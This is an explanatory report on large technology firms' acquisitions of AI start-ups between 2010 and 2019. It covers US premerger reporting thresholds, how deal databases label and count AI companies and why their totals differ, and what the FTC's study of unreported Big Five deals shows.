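# Acquisitions of AI start-ups by large technology firms, 2010 to 2019

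## Background: the buyers, the start-ups and the records of their deals

Between 2010 and 2019 a small group of large American technology firms bought dozens of start-ups working on artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data to do tasks such as recognising speech, interpreting images or making predictions. The buyers included Google (owned by Alphabet since 2015), Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook (now Meta), IBM and Intel. Apple bought Siri, the maker of a voice assistant, in 2010. Amazon bought the British company Evi, whose work contributed to the Alexa assistant, in 2013, and Google bought DeepMind, a research laboratory in London, in 2014. These are among the best-known cases in Axios' *The AI acquisitions war*, a news article based on a count by the data firm CB Insights of more than 50 such purchases since 2010.

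An AI start-up is a young private company whose product or research relies on AI. The term is imprecise because much ordinary software contains some AI, and the services that track company sales each define "AI start-up" differently.

### What it means to buy a company

In an acquisition, one firm (the acquirer) takes over all of another (the target), or enough of it to run it, usually by buying its shares. Shares carry votes to elect the directors, who appoint the managers, so whoever holds most of the shares decides what the company does.

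The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is one of two federal agencies that enforce competition law. It defined control of a company in *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021), its report on purchases by five large technology firms. HSR stands for the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the law on reporting mergers. An acquirer controls a corporation if it holds at least half of the voting shares or has a contractual right to appoint at least half of the directors. It controls an unincorporated business if it has a right to at least half of the profits, or to at least half of the assets if the business closes. Anything less is a minority stake. The holder of a minority stake may share in the profits and have some influence, but cannot give orders.

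A firm that buys all of a company's shares gets the whole company, including its contracts, its debts and any lawsuits against it. In an asset purchase, the buyer chooses what to take and the seller keeps the rest. The FTC counted a deal as an asset acquisition if the buyer took at least 10 percent of the assets of a company, division or research group, or enough assets to form a working business unit. It had separate categories for patent-only purchases, exclusive licences and "hiring events". In a hiring event, no company changed hands, but a firm hired at least a quarter of the non-sales staff of a company or unit within one year.

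The buyer of an AI start-up typically gets its code and trained models, the data behind them, its staff, and perhaps some patents and a few customers. Because the staff can resign right after the sale, acquirers often hold back part of the money for founders and key employees and pay it later or only if certain conditions are met. This matters most in an acqui-hire, a purchase made mainly to employ the target's people.

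### Why AI start-ups became attractive

Much of the interest goes back to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple numerical units, and it learns by adjusting the connections between them as it works through examples. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for about 15 percent of the pictures, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. At around the same time, research groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM found that deep networks also transcribed speech with fewer errors than older methods.

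Photographs and speech were already central to what the large firms sold, so the commercial uses of deep learning were easy to see. It needs very many examples and a lot of computing power, and the firms had both, as well as cash. They were short of people who knew how to make the networks work. Neural networks had been a minority interest in computer science for years, few professors taught them, and a doctorate takes years to finish. A firm that wanted a team at once could compete with rivals to recruit researchers one by one, or it could buy a company where several already worked together. Google took the second course in 2013, when it bought the small company that Hinton had formed with Krizhevsky and Sutskever.

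Axios attributes the rush to this scarcity of expertise and adds that the large firms were also competing for data and ideas. The same article says that ten very large companies had 10 percent of the world's AI talent. That is a striking concentration, but it means that 90 percent worked elsewhere, and the figure depends heavily on who counts as talent.

There were also more companies to buy. *Acquiring AI Companies* (Corrigan, Luong and Schoeberl, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the number of AI companies founded in the United States each year rose by 75 percent between 2014 and 2017. Many founders had reason to sell, because research is expensive and a laboratory may go for years without a product. DeepMind had raised more than $26 million by the spring of 2012 and still had no product when Google paid more than $600 million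 for it. The price cannot have been based on existing sales, so Google was paying for the staff or for what it thought they would build, but the price alone does not show which.

### The buyers

Five of the firms, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, are often called the Big Five. The FTC chose them for its study because they were among the largest American companies by stock-market value. They grew greatly over the period, according to figures the FTC took from their annual reports.

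| Firm | Main business | Revenue in 2010 | Revenue in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Search and online advertising | $29.3 billion | $182.5 billion |
| Amazon | Online retail, cloud computing | $34.2 billion | $386 billion |
| Apple | Phones, computers and related services | $65.2 billion | $274.5 billion |
| Facebook | Social media, paid for by advertising | about $2 billion | about $86 billion |
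| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | $62.5 billion | $168 billion (2021) |

IBM and Intel are older companies outside the Big Five. IBM sells software, computers and services to other businesses, and Intel makes the processors inside most personal computers.

*The 9 Companies Behind the A.I. Acquisition Boom* (Vanian, 2018), an article in the business magazine *Fortune*, describes the different uses that buyers had for AI. Facebook was using deep learning to clean up its News Feed, the stream of posts that each user sees. Amazon matched products to shoppers' tastes and screened the produce in its grocery deliveries. Microsoft wanted data-analysis tools to sell to cloud customers, and it had a voice assistant, Cortana. Intel bought start-ups because it hoped to design specialised chips to run other people's AI.

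Sources differ on which firms bought the most AI start-ups. Vanian's list, which uses CB Insights figures from 2010 to mid-2018, begins with Alphabet, Apple and Facebook. Four companies tie for fourth place, including the marketing-software firm Meltwater, and IBM does not appear. Corrigan and colleagues used a different database, PitchBook, and counted from 2014 to 2023. Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Intel lead their table of the most frequent buyers, and Facebook, IBM and the network-equipment maker Cisco share fifth place. The table includes only firms with at least ten purchases, so it leaves out Amazon, which made six. The summary of the same study puts Alphabet ahead of Microsoft. Whether a top five includes IBM or Facebook therefore depends on the source and the years, and a difference of two or three deals between firms means little.

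### Where the records come from

Anyone who wants to study these purchases has three kinds of record to work with: deal databases, company accounts, and filings with antitrust agencies.

CB Insights, PitchBook and Crunchbase are commercial databases of company financings and sales. Their staff gather entries from sources such as press releases and company websites, and label them by industry and technology. Nearly every published count of AI deals rests on one of these databases, because only they let a researcher list the deals with the names of both parties. Corrigan and colleagues warn that the databases may miss deals that nobody reported publicly, and that the AI label may favour companies that talk up their AI.

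Company accounts are audited but far less detailed. A listed American firm must publish what it spent on acquisitions in the year, but it describes individually only the deals large enough to matter to investors. A firm with revenue above $100 billion will include a $20 million start-up in a total for small purchases. The accounts also don't show how much of the price was for the start-up's staff. When a firm buys a company, it divides the price among the items it can identify, such as software, patents and customer relationships, and books the remainder as "goodwill". US accounting rules do not allow it to list the workforce as a separate asset, so if it pays mostly for a team of researchers, most of the price ends up as goodwill.

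Filings with the antitrust agencies are the most detailed of the three. The parties must supply financial data and some of the internal documents in which they planned and assessed the deal. But the law requires filings only for certain deals, and the public never sees them.

### The US reporting rules

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning certain large purchases must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing the deal. The FTC's *What Is the Premerger Notification Program?* (2024) sets out the procedure. Officials can demand more documents to look further, which usually extends the wait until 30 days after the companies supply them. If officials conclude that the deal may break the law, they can ask a federal court to stop it.

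Whether the parties must file depends on three tests. Almost every deal meets the commerce test, which requires only that one party's activity affect commerce. The size-of-transaction test looks at the value of what the acquirer will hold after the deal, including any shares it already owned. Nobody has to file if that value is at or below a threshold, which has a base figure of $50 million. The FTC has revised the threshold each year since 2005 in line with gross national product, so it appears in official documents as "$50 million (as adjusted)". It rose from $63.4 million in February 2010 to $90 million in April 2019, according to a list published by the legal-news site Mondaq. It was $92 million when the FTC published its study in 2021, and the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) raised it to $133.9 million. The threshold in force on the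 date of the purchase applies.

Above a second figure, $200 million as adjusted ($368 million in 2021), the parties must file whatever their size, unless an exemption applies. Between the two figures, they must file only if they meet the size-of-person test, in which "person" means a company together with everything under the same ultimate owner. One side must have annual sales or assets of at least $100 million as adjusted, which any of the large technology firms has many times over, so the result depends on the start-up. For a target that does no manufacturing, the U.S. Code (2017) sets the threshold at $10 million of total assets, as adjusted, and sales below $100 million do not count toward it.

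Suppose that in 2021 a large firm bought a software start-up for $300 million, and that the start-up had $12 million in the bank and almost no sales. The price lies between $92 million and $368 million, so the size-of-person test applies. The asset threshold, adjusted in the same proportion as the others, was about $18.4 million that year. The start-up falls short, so nobody has to file. With $20 million in the bank, the same start-up would have met the test. The skill of its staff does not count, because it is not on the balance sheet.

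Other deals are exempt from filing at any price. Some exemptions cover everyday trade, such as an airline's purchase of new jets, but the one that matters most for AI covers foreign companies. According to the FTC, buying a foreign company may not require a filing if the buyer does not gain control, or if the target has too little connection with the United States, measured by its American sales. A foreign laboratory with no product has no American sales, so a firm could buy one for a very large sum without having to notify the US agencies. The agencies can still challenge a deal that did not have to be reported, but they have to find out about it first.

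Outsiders also cannot work from the filings that do exist, because the agencies do not disclose a filing's contents, or even that a company has made one, except in legal proceedings and a few other cases. The agencies publish yearly totals, such as the 2,089 transactions that companies reported in fiscal year 2019, but these cover every industry.

In February 2020 the FTC used its power to demand information for a study and ordered the Big Five to list every purchase they had made from 2010 to 2019 without notifying regulators. It then checked their answers against four commercial databases. The result is the fullest official record of the decade's smaller deals, but it leaves out IBM and Intel. Because the law protects confidential business information, the FTC published only combined figures, with no names and no separate category for AI.

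None of these sources records a motive. Corrigan and colleagues suggest several possible motives for buying an AI company, including gaining staff, extending a product and getting rid of a competitor, but they could not tell from their data which applied to any given deal. People close to the field disagreed. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Axios that the pattern was consistent with large firms consolidating to expand their reach and market share. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, thought the purchases reflected the strategic importance of AI and "nothing more". Counts of acquisitions are often used as evidence in this argument, but they cannot settle it without information about what the firms were buying and why.

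## How a count of AI acquisitions is made

Published totals for AI acquisitions range from dozens to thousands, and much of the difference comes from the counting rules. CB Insights (2019) counted 635 purchases of AI companies from 2010 to 31 August 2019. Corrigan and colleagues found 2,010 between 2014 and 2023. Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies*, looked only at the Big Five and found 71 AI targets among the 347 companies these firms bought from January 2015 to July 2025.

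Analysts who count AI acquisitions all follow much the same process, but their rules differ at nearly every step. They collect announcements of company sales, decide which targets are AI companies, assign each deal to a parent firm, set the period, remove duplicates and publish a total.

| Rule | CB Insights | Corrigan and colleagues | Bottan and Gautier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010 to August 2019 | 2014 to 2023 | 2015 to July 2025 |
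| Acquirers | Any company | Any company, but acquirer or target must be American | Big Five |
| Test for an AI target | Own definition, by type of business | PitchBook label or keyword | Crunchbase tag |
| Purchases by subsidiaries | Left out | Included | Left out |
| AI targets found | 635 | 2,010 | 71 |

### Collecting the deals

A count of acquisitions depends on how an acquisition is defined. Corrigan and colleagues included only deals in which a single acquirer bought the whole company. Fewer than 20 deals in PitchBook had several buyers, so the single-buyer condition hardly matters, but requiring a full purchase can exclude large deals. It would exclude Ford's 2017 deal with Argo AI, a developer of self-driving software, in which Ford committed $1 billion in return for a majority stake. CB Insights treated that deal as an acquisition and, in a passage that Boing Boing (2018) quotes,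 named it as one of only two AI sales with a disclosed price of $1 billion or more.

The count also depends on the database. Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2022), in *How Do Top Acquirers Compare in Technology Mergers?*, matched a list of technology deals from S&P, a financial-data company, against SDC, an older merger database that covers all industries. S&P records a purchase once the acquirer holds more than half of the votes, while SDC also includes minority stakes. Roughly half of the S&P deals had no match in SDC. Of the SDC deals with no match in S&P, fewer than one in ten were majority purchases. Jin and colleagues concluded that the gaps were mostly in SDC, so a researcher who relied on SDC alone could have missed a large share of the technology deals.

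*Evaluating the SDC Mergers and Acquisitions Database* (Barnes, Harp and Oler, 2014) compared 20 years of SDC data with a hand-collected set and found the hand-collected set generally more accurate, though SDC improved over time. SDC's errors were more common for small acquirers whose share prices were low relative to the book value of their assets. Google and Apple don't fit that description, which is mildly reassuring for a study of large technology firms, but it doesn't show how accurately SDC records the details of their small targets.

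For small private companies, the closest evidence on how complete databases are comes from venture capital, the money that investors put into start-ups. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2002), in *How well do venture capital databases reflect actual investments?*, checked the contracts of 143 financings against the two main databases of the time and found that the databases left out about 15 percent of the financings. Retterath and Braun, in *Benchmarking Venture Capital Databases*, did the same with eight databases and 339 financing rounds. PitchBook and Crunchbase were among the three best, but large rounds were still more likely than small ones to appear. If acquisitions follow the same pattern, databases are most likely to miss the cheapest ones.

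### Deciding which targets are AI companies

Anyone counting AI acquisitions needs their own test for which companies count as AI companies, because official industry codes are too broad. Jin and colleagues point out that even under the most detailed codes in the standard North American classification, many acquired technology companies fall under headings such as "Software Publishers".

CB Insights' definition of an AI company covers start-ups that sell AI software, start-ups that use AI to develop their main product (a diagnostic device, for example), makers of processors for AI work, and consultancies that tailor AI to individual clients. It includes self-driving cars, trucks and tractors, but excludes other robotics companies that mainly make hardware and companies that work purely on virtual reality. On a plain reading, these exclusions rule out Google's purchase of the robot maker Boston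 Dynamics in 2013 and Facebook's purchase of the headset maker Oculus in 2014.

Some acquired companies are hard to classify under any definition of an AI company. When CB Insights credited Google with 14 AI acquisitions in 2018, it noted that it had excluded Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to build the best machine-learning model. Apple had 13 at the time, so deciding two or three borderline cases differently could have changed which company ranked first.

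Corrigan and colleagues started with the 38,599 companies that PitchBook had placed in its AI and machine learning "vertical". PitchBook's verticals are specialised markets that cut across industries. The researchers then searched PitchBook's keywords, which come from companies' websites, press releases and product types, for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and terms ending in "ai" or "ml". The search added 2,259 companies, or about 6 percent.

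They applied this test to both acquirers and targets, and included a deal if either one passed. Their full dataset of 4,586 "AI acquisitions" therefore includes Alphabet's purchase of Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, and Meta's purchase of Giphy, a library of animated images. In 2,576 of the deals, more than half, an AI company bought a non-AI company. The other 2,010 deals had AI targets, and only that number is comparable with the 635 from CB Insights.

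Corrigan and colleagues class Apple as a non-AI company that buys AI companies, and give its 2023 purchase of the French start-up Datakalab as their example. The label is odd, since Apple makes Siri. The full dataset includes Alphabet's and Meta's purchases of non-AI companies but not Apple's, so a ranking of firms drawn from all 4,586 deals would understate Apple's acquisitions. The researchers avoid this by ranking acquirers only by their purchases of AI companies.

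Bottan and Gautier's data show how much can depend on one search term. Crunchbase attaches industry tags to each company, about four on average, and "Artificial Intelligence" and "Machine Learning" are separate tags. Of the 71 Big Five targets with at least one of these tags, 49 have both, 18 have only the AI tag and 4 have only the machine-learning tag. The same list of companies therefore yields several totals:

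| Which tags the counter requires | Calculation | AI targets |
|---|---|---|
| Both tags | 49 | 49 |
| "Machine Learning" | 49 + 4 | 53 |
| "Artificial Intelligence" | 49 + 18 | 67 |
| Either tag | 49 + 18 + 4 | 71 |

The loosest rule for which companies count as AI gives a total 45 percent higher than the strictest. Bottan and Gautier chose the loosest, reasoning that machine learning is a branch of AI, so every company tagged with it should count.

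Researchers can also ignore the tags and search the text that describes each company. For *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, the analytics firm NetBase Quid searched business descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". This search would miss a start-up that wrote only about "computer vision" or "speech recognition", which many of the early targets worked on.

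More recently, researchers have used language models to decide which companies count as AI companies. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) used a model to judge, from company descriptions, whether each company backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator was AI-related. The prompt defined an AI-related company as one involved in the "research, development, or application of AI". A model can interpret descriptions more flexibly than a keyword search, but this definition is broad enough to include a grocer that uses AI to forecast stock levels.

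### How often the label is wrong

*The State of AI 2019*, a 2019 report by the British start-up investor MMC Ventures, is the best-known check of whether companies labelled as AI start-ups merit the label. MMC's staff individually reviewed 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in the 13 European countries the firm considered most active in AI. In 1,580 of them, or 56 percent, they found evidence that AI was material to what the company offered. The report rounds this share to "approximately 60%".

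The rounded figure spread widely, as in Computing's headline *Forty per cent of AI start-ups in Europe aren't involved in AI*, which overstates the finding. MMC checked whether AI was central to each company's offer. A start-up could fail that check while still using some AI, or because its public material described its technology poorly.

The mislabelled companies had not necessarily lied. David Kelnar, MMC's head of research, said the label often came from third-party analytics websites, according to an article from the business school HEC Paris. The companies had little reason to correct the mistake, because start-ups with the label attracted 15 to 50 percent more funding than other technology firms. Crunchbase, whose tags Bottan and Gautier rely on, was also one of the databases MMC used for its figures.

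Cutting every acquisition total by 44 percent would be a mistake, because MMC looked at all young companies with the AI label, whereas acquirers choose their targets and usually examine the technology before they pay. A firm such as Google is unlikely to mistake an ordinary software company for an AI laboratory, but it may well buy a software company that a database has wrongly labelled as AI. Corrigan and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 of their own deals against company websites and news reports, but they give no error rate. Such a check can find deals that do not belong on the list, but not AI companies missing from it.

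*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) measured both kinds of error in a count of AI research papers. The study tagged about 121,500 scientific papers by keyword and then had a language model read the full texts. Taking the model's verdict as correct, 79 percent of the papers that the keywords marked as AI really were, and the keywords caught 62 percent of all the AI papers. The two errors partly cancelled out, so the keyword total of 10,946 was 22 percent below the model's 14,004, but the list of papers was much less reliable than that figure suggests. Papers are not companies, and the model makes mistakes too, but a count of acquisitions can also reach a reasonable total with many wrong or missing entries, which matters a great deal to anyone who then studies what happened to the companies on the list.

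### Assigning each deal to a parent firm

Large firms often buy other companies through their subsidiaries. CB Insights counts only purchases that the parent company makes directly. Bottan and Gautier do the same, and they acknowledge that their data may therefore miss start-ups that the Big Five bought through subsidiaries.

Corrigan and colleagues used PitchBook's records to link subsidiaries to their parents. They assigned each subsidiary its parent's headquarters location and classed it as an AI company if its parent was one. Their table of top acquirers lists Alphabet rather than Google, which suggests that they also credited parents with their subsidiaries' deals, although they don't state this in their method section.

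The difference is clearest for Alphabet, which owns several companies besides Google, including the self-driving car developer Waymo. If Waymo buys a start-up, the deal should count toward Alphabet under the subsidiary-to-parent rule, but it is left out under CB Insights' rule. The company name in a published list doesn't reliably show which rule was used. CB Insights credits its 14 deals to "Google", and Vanian lists the same 14, taken from CB Insights, under "Alphabet".

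Ownership also changes over time. Verizon bought Yahoo in 2017, after Yahoo had itself bought many companies. Jin and colleagues count the Yahoo purchase as Verizon's and leave Yahoo's earlier deals with Yahoo. A database that looks up only the current owner would assign all those deals to Verizon, even though Yahoo made them before Verizon owned it. The same error could occur in a count for Microsoft, which bought the professional network LinkedIn in 2016.

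### Fixing the period and the field of buyers

CB Insights has changed the start year of its count more than once. In 2016 it reported nearly 140 AI acquisitions since 2011, according to *CNBC* (2016). CB Insights' *The Race For AI* (2017) gave a total of more than 200 since 2012. By 2019 the count began in 2010. A 2012 start leaves out Apple's purchase of Siri. Corrigan and colleagues' 2014 start also leaves out Evi and the company that Geoffrey Hinton formed with two students, both sold in 2013.

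The end date also affects the count. CB Insights' total of 635 acquisitions stops in August 2019, and more than 140 of those deals fell in that year. At that rate, the last four months would have added about 70 more, so 635 is too low as a total for the decade.

A deal also has at least two dates. Jin and colleagues use the day the sale closed, while news reports usually appear when the parties announce the deal. Microsoft announced its plan to buy Nuance, a speech-recognition company, in April 2021, and the sale closed in March 2022, so the deal falls in 2021 or 2022 depending on which date is used.

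A count also depends on which acquirers it includes. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Businesses* (Soni, Sharma et al., 2019) ranks firms by their purchases of AI start-ups from January 2010 to January 2019, but it covers only the 119 or so corporate groups that took part in NIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2018. Its top five includes IBM, which is not among the six most active acquirers that CB Insights named later in 2019.

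The requirement that one party be American removes deals between, say, a French acquirer and a German target from the overall total. It does not affect the count for any of the seven large firms, because all of them are American.

Two counts can have similar totals but include different deals. For 2018, CB Insights reports 166 acquisitions, and the yearly table in Corrigan and colleagues' study gives 179 AI targets. One count omits deals with no American party and the other omits deals by subsidiaries, so the two lists must differ by more than 13 entries.

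### Removing duplicates and publishing the total

Databases often receive several reports of the same sale, from the acquirer's press release, the target's website and the newspapers, sometimes with different dates or spellings. Combining two databases makes duplicates more likely. To avoid them, NetBase Quid took its companies from one database, CapIQ, and added from Crunchbase only those that CapIQ lacked. This works as long as both databases use the same name for a company.

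Tags can also produce duplicates. In Bottan and Gautier's data, the AI tag occurs 67 times and the machine-learning tag 53 times. Adding the two gives 120 but counts 49 companies twice, so they merged the tags before counting.

Errors also enter at the last step, when somebody writes up the result. Corrigan and colleagues' summary and the body of their study give different numbers for the same things:

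| | Summary | Body |
|---|---|---|
| All deals, 2014 to 2023 | 4,354 | 4,586 |
| Deals in 2014 | 225 | 247 |
| Deals in 2023 | 494 | 523 |
| Apple | 28 | 30 |
| Alphabet | 23 | 18 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 21 |
| Meta | 16 | 14 |

The study does not explain the mismatch. One of its appendices sorts the deals into types that add up to 4,359, close to the summary's total, so the summary and that appendix probably use a different version of the data from the body. The body has 232 more deals than the summary but five fewer for Alphabet and two fewer for Meta, so some purchases must have left the list, changed owner or lost their AI label between versions. The body's figures are safer to use because they match the study's year-by-year table.

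News reports add further confusion. Vanian gives 14 deals as Alphabet's total since 2010, while ITBusiness.ca's *These nine companies have acquired the most AI startups* reports the same 14 for 2012 to 2017. Soni and colleagues write that, according to CB Insights, the yearly number of acquisitions "increased to 422%" between 2013 and 2017. VRROOM's *Google And Apple Race To Acquire Top AI Startups* gives the underlying figures as 22 deals and 115, which is an increase of 422 percent, to more than five times the starting number.

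### Why past counts change

A database's count of AI acquisitions for a given year can change years later, because its staff sometimes learn of an old deal or relabel a company already in its records. For example, a start-up sold in 2012 may have described its product as "predictive analytics" or "speech recognition" because few buyers were then looking for "AI". If someone later adds the AI tag, the total for 2012 rises by one.

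Some databases also replace old information with new. Delanghe (2015), in *Securities Data Company and Zephyr, Data Sources for M&A Research*, found that Zephyr, a merger database, continuously overwrote its data on firms. A researcher who consults such a database today sees the firm's latest description, which may not match the firm on the day of its sale.

A change in how a database labels companies can look like a change in acquirers' strategy. Bottan and Gautier warn that if a database tags early targets "Machine Learning" and later ones "Artificial Intelligence", acquirers will seem to have moved from one field to the other even if they bought similar companies throughout. Relabelling can also raise or lower measured growth rates. If older companies never receive the AI tag, the counts for early years are too low and growth looks too fast. Adding the tag later corrects some of this.

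CB Insights' published figures for the same year change. *Powering opportunity*, an article from the law firm White & Case, cites 110 AI acquisitions for 2017, while VRROOM gives 115. The 2019 edition reports 166 for 2018, a 38 percent increase, which implies about 120 for 2017. The count for 2013 also seems to have grown. An increase from 22 deals to 166 would be about 7.5x, but the 2019 edition describes it as "more than 6x", which fits a 2013 total of 24 to 27.

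The totals for later years support the same conclusion. CB Insights' *The Race For AI* (2021) reports more than 1,000 acquisitions since 2010, including 90-odd in the first months of 2021, and a 34 percent fall in the number of deals in 2020. The 2019 edition implies no more than 495 up to the end of 2018. If all these figures are right, there were at least 245 deals in 2019, but the pace of the first eight months would have produced only about 210. Either the last four months of 2019 were unusually busy, or CB Insights later added older deals to its list.

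## Deals and prices that the databases miss

Commercial databases can miss deals that never became public. The best check on them is the FTC's 2021 study of the Big Five, because the firms had to answer its questions by law.

### What the Big Five had to list

The FTC sent its orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it conduct broad studies without a specific enforcement purpose. Each firm had to list every transaction it completed between 1 January 2010 and 31 December 2019 without notifying the antitrust agencies, and to give the terms, structure and purpose of each one. FTC staff then searched PitchBook, Crunchbase, S&P's 451 Research and Refinitiv (the company behind SDC) for deals by the same firms, and told the firms about any that seemed to be missing from their answers.

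In this study, "unreported" means only that the agencies received no notice of the deal, though the press may have covered it at length.

The five firms listed 819 transactions of nine types:

| Type of transaction | Number |
|---|---|
| Control of a corporation | 382 |
| Purchase of assets | 150 |
| Hiring event | 101 |
| Purchase of patents alone | 91 |
| Minority stake in a corporation | 45 |
| Control of an unincorporated business | 27 |
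| Minority stake in an unincorporated business | 12 |
| Exclusive licence | 8 |
| Other right to profits or gains | 3 |
| Total | 819 |

Of the 819 transactions, 409 gave the acquirer control of a company. The rest included purchases of patents, licences and group hires, so 819 overstates the number of companies bought. But 409 understates the number of businesses absorbed, since some of the 150 asset purchases will have taken over a working business without buying the company that owned it.

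The table leaves out some of the firms' deals. The FTC excluded about 50 more transactions under $1 million, patent purchases under $2.5 million and 160 financial investments. The choice of which deals to include can change the total greatly. *Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) counted more than 250 acquisitions by Google, but some 6,000 companies once it included those that Google had invested in or supported in kind.

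### How large the deals were

To compare prices, the FTC excluded hiring events, patent purchases and the few remaining deals under $1 million, which left 616 transactions. For each deal, this table uses the reporting threshold in force on the day it closed.

| Price | Deals | Share | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $5 million | 145 | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 93 | 15.1% | 38.6% |
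| $10 million to $25 million | 162 | 26.3% | 64.9% |
| $25 million to $50 million | 84 | 13.6% | 78.6% |
| $50 million to the reporting threshold | 38 | 6.2% | 84.7% |
| Above the reporting threshold | 94 | 15.3% | 100% |

Of the 616 deals in the table, 400 (about 65 percent) cost less than $25 million and 238 cost less than $10 million. The median price was therefore between $10 million and $25 million.

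The study leaves out the deals that the firms did notify, which were above the threshold, so the median for all their purchases may be higher. Even if the five firms had notified 180 more deals over the decade, though, the median would still be under $25 million.

### Large deals that needed no notice

The 94 deals above the threshold were not necessarily breaches of the law, since the size-of-person test or an exemption may have excused them.

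The FTC does not say which rule excused which deal, but only 31 of the 94 targets were foreign, so the exemption for foreign companies can account for about a third of the deals at most. Many of the others were probably excused because the target had too few assets on its balance sheet.

Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, estimated how many deals across the American economy are not notified to antitrust authorities because the target's intangible assets are left out of its accounts. US accounting rules keep nearly all the software, brands and research that a company develops itself off its balance sheet. When another company buys it, the acquirer values these assets and records them in its own accounts. Kepler and colleagues used those valuations to estimate what the target's assets would have been before the sale if the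 rules had counted them. On average, identifiable intangible assets made up 47 percent of the price. Counting them would have added about 263 notified deals a year, worth some $33 billion, mostly in pharmaceuticals and technology.

The researchers also read correspondence between company lawyers and the FTC. Officials told the lawyers to follow the rules strictly, even when the lawyers had pointed out that a deal would need a notice if intangible assets counted. The gap therefore comes from the rules, which can let a firm buy a valuable company without filing a notice if that company owns little on paper.

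It is harder to tell whether firms also arrange their deals to avoid notice. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *Serial Acquisitions in Tech*, looked for prices bunched just under the threshold, as one would expect if acquirers were lowering prices to stay below it. They found none, even among American targets alone. But they could test only deals with disclosed values, and an acquirer that wanted to avoid attention would be unlikely to publish the price.

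Kepler and colleagues found that the proportion of unreported deals rose after accounting rule-makers announced a standard that would put more assets on balance sheets, but before the standard became compulsory. They take this as evidence that firms have some choice over whether a deal needs a notice. A firm could avoid a notice by hurrying a purchase, without changing its price.

Counting the price differently would have put few more of the Big Five's deals over the reporting threshold. According to the FTC, three more would have passed it if the price had included the target's debts, and nine more if it had included deferred pay.

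European rules let large purchases through in a similar way. The European Commission decides which mergers to review mostly by the companies' turnover, and a laboratory without a product has hardly any. Blankertz and colleagues found that the Commission had reviewed only four of Google's acquisitions since 2004, less than 2 percent of the total, and DeepMind was not one of the four.

### What the study cannot show

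Slaughter (2021), in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter Regarding Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions*, regretted that the law kept the FTC from publishing figures for each company. She saw the study's value more in the overall pattern of purchases than in any single deal the agency might have wanted to challenge.

The five firms averaged 20 hiring events each, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 17. That means one or two of them had far more than the others, but nobody outside the agency can tell from the study which ones.

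The FTC sorted targets by the broad sectors in S&P's database and named the eight largest, led by mobile devices and software, business applications, and internet content and commerce. AI is not one of the eight, and an AI start-up could be classified under any of them. A company that made a voice assistant for phones might well be listed under mobile devices and software.

The study omits IBM and Intel, as well as every deal that the Big Five reported to antitrust regulators. These reported deals are relatively few, but they include the most expensive purchases, which contribute most to any dollar total.

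The FTC used the databases to check the firms but did not publish how many deals each database had missed. Its figures allow a rough estimate for S&P, which Jin and colleagues found more complete than SDC for technology companies. After the FTC removed hiring events and patents, S&P had no sector for about 270 of the remaining transactions. This is partly because S&P tracks only majority purchases, and 218 of the remaining transactions were asset purchases, minority stakes, licences and the like. Even if all 218 were missing from S&P, at least 50 purchases of control, or about one in eight, also had no sector. That share is only a rough guide to how many S&P had missed, because some of these targets may have been outside technology, or the FTC may have failed to match a name.

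Other public counts also look low beside the FTC's. According to Jin and colleagues, a panel of experts advising the British government estimated in March 2019 that the five firms had made more than 400 acquisitions worldwide over ten years. That figure should include notified deals. The FTC's list excludes them and still contains 409 purchases of control and 150 of assets, over a slightly later period.

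A firm's own count can be higher still. Google listed 79 deals in its annual report for 2011, while the FTC found only 53 that year across all five firms. Google's count presumably included patents, very small purchases or notified deals, which the FTC excluded. Google no longer gave a number for 2013.

### Apple's hundred companies

In February 2021 Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, told shareholders that the company had bought about 100 companies in six years, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. CB Insights had counted 20 AI purchases by Apple between 2010 and August 2019, more than by any other firm. The gap between the two figures is not a count of missed AI deals, because Cook's figure was not limited to AI companies and covered a different period.

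Cook's six years ran from early 2015 to early 2021, while the CB Insights count began five years earlier and ended 18 months sooner. Corrigan and colleagues' figure of 30 AI targets for Apple is a better comparison because it covers ten years that include all six of Cook's. By PitchBook's labels, then, fewer than a third of Cook's 100 companies worked on AI.

Cook's total also covered companies of every kind. In the year before the meeting, Apple had bought several AI companies, a payments start-up, a podcast business and a virtual-reality events company. In 2018 it had bought Shazam, the song-recognition company, for $400 million. Cook gave no list and did not say whether the total included purchases of assets or teams.

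Cook's figure is nevertheless good evidence that the databases miss some Apple deals. Jin and colleagues found exactly 100 Apple acquisitions in S&P's data for the 11 years from 2010 to 2020. Some of those, such as Siri, came before Cook's six years began, so S&P's data must include fewer than 100 for that period. If the 100 deals were spread evenly over the 11 years, about 55 would fall within Cook's six, and roughly 45 would be missing.

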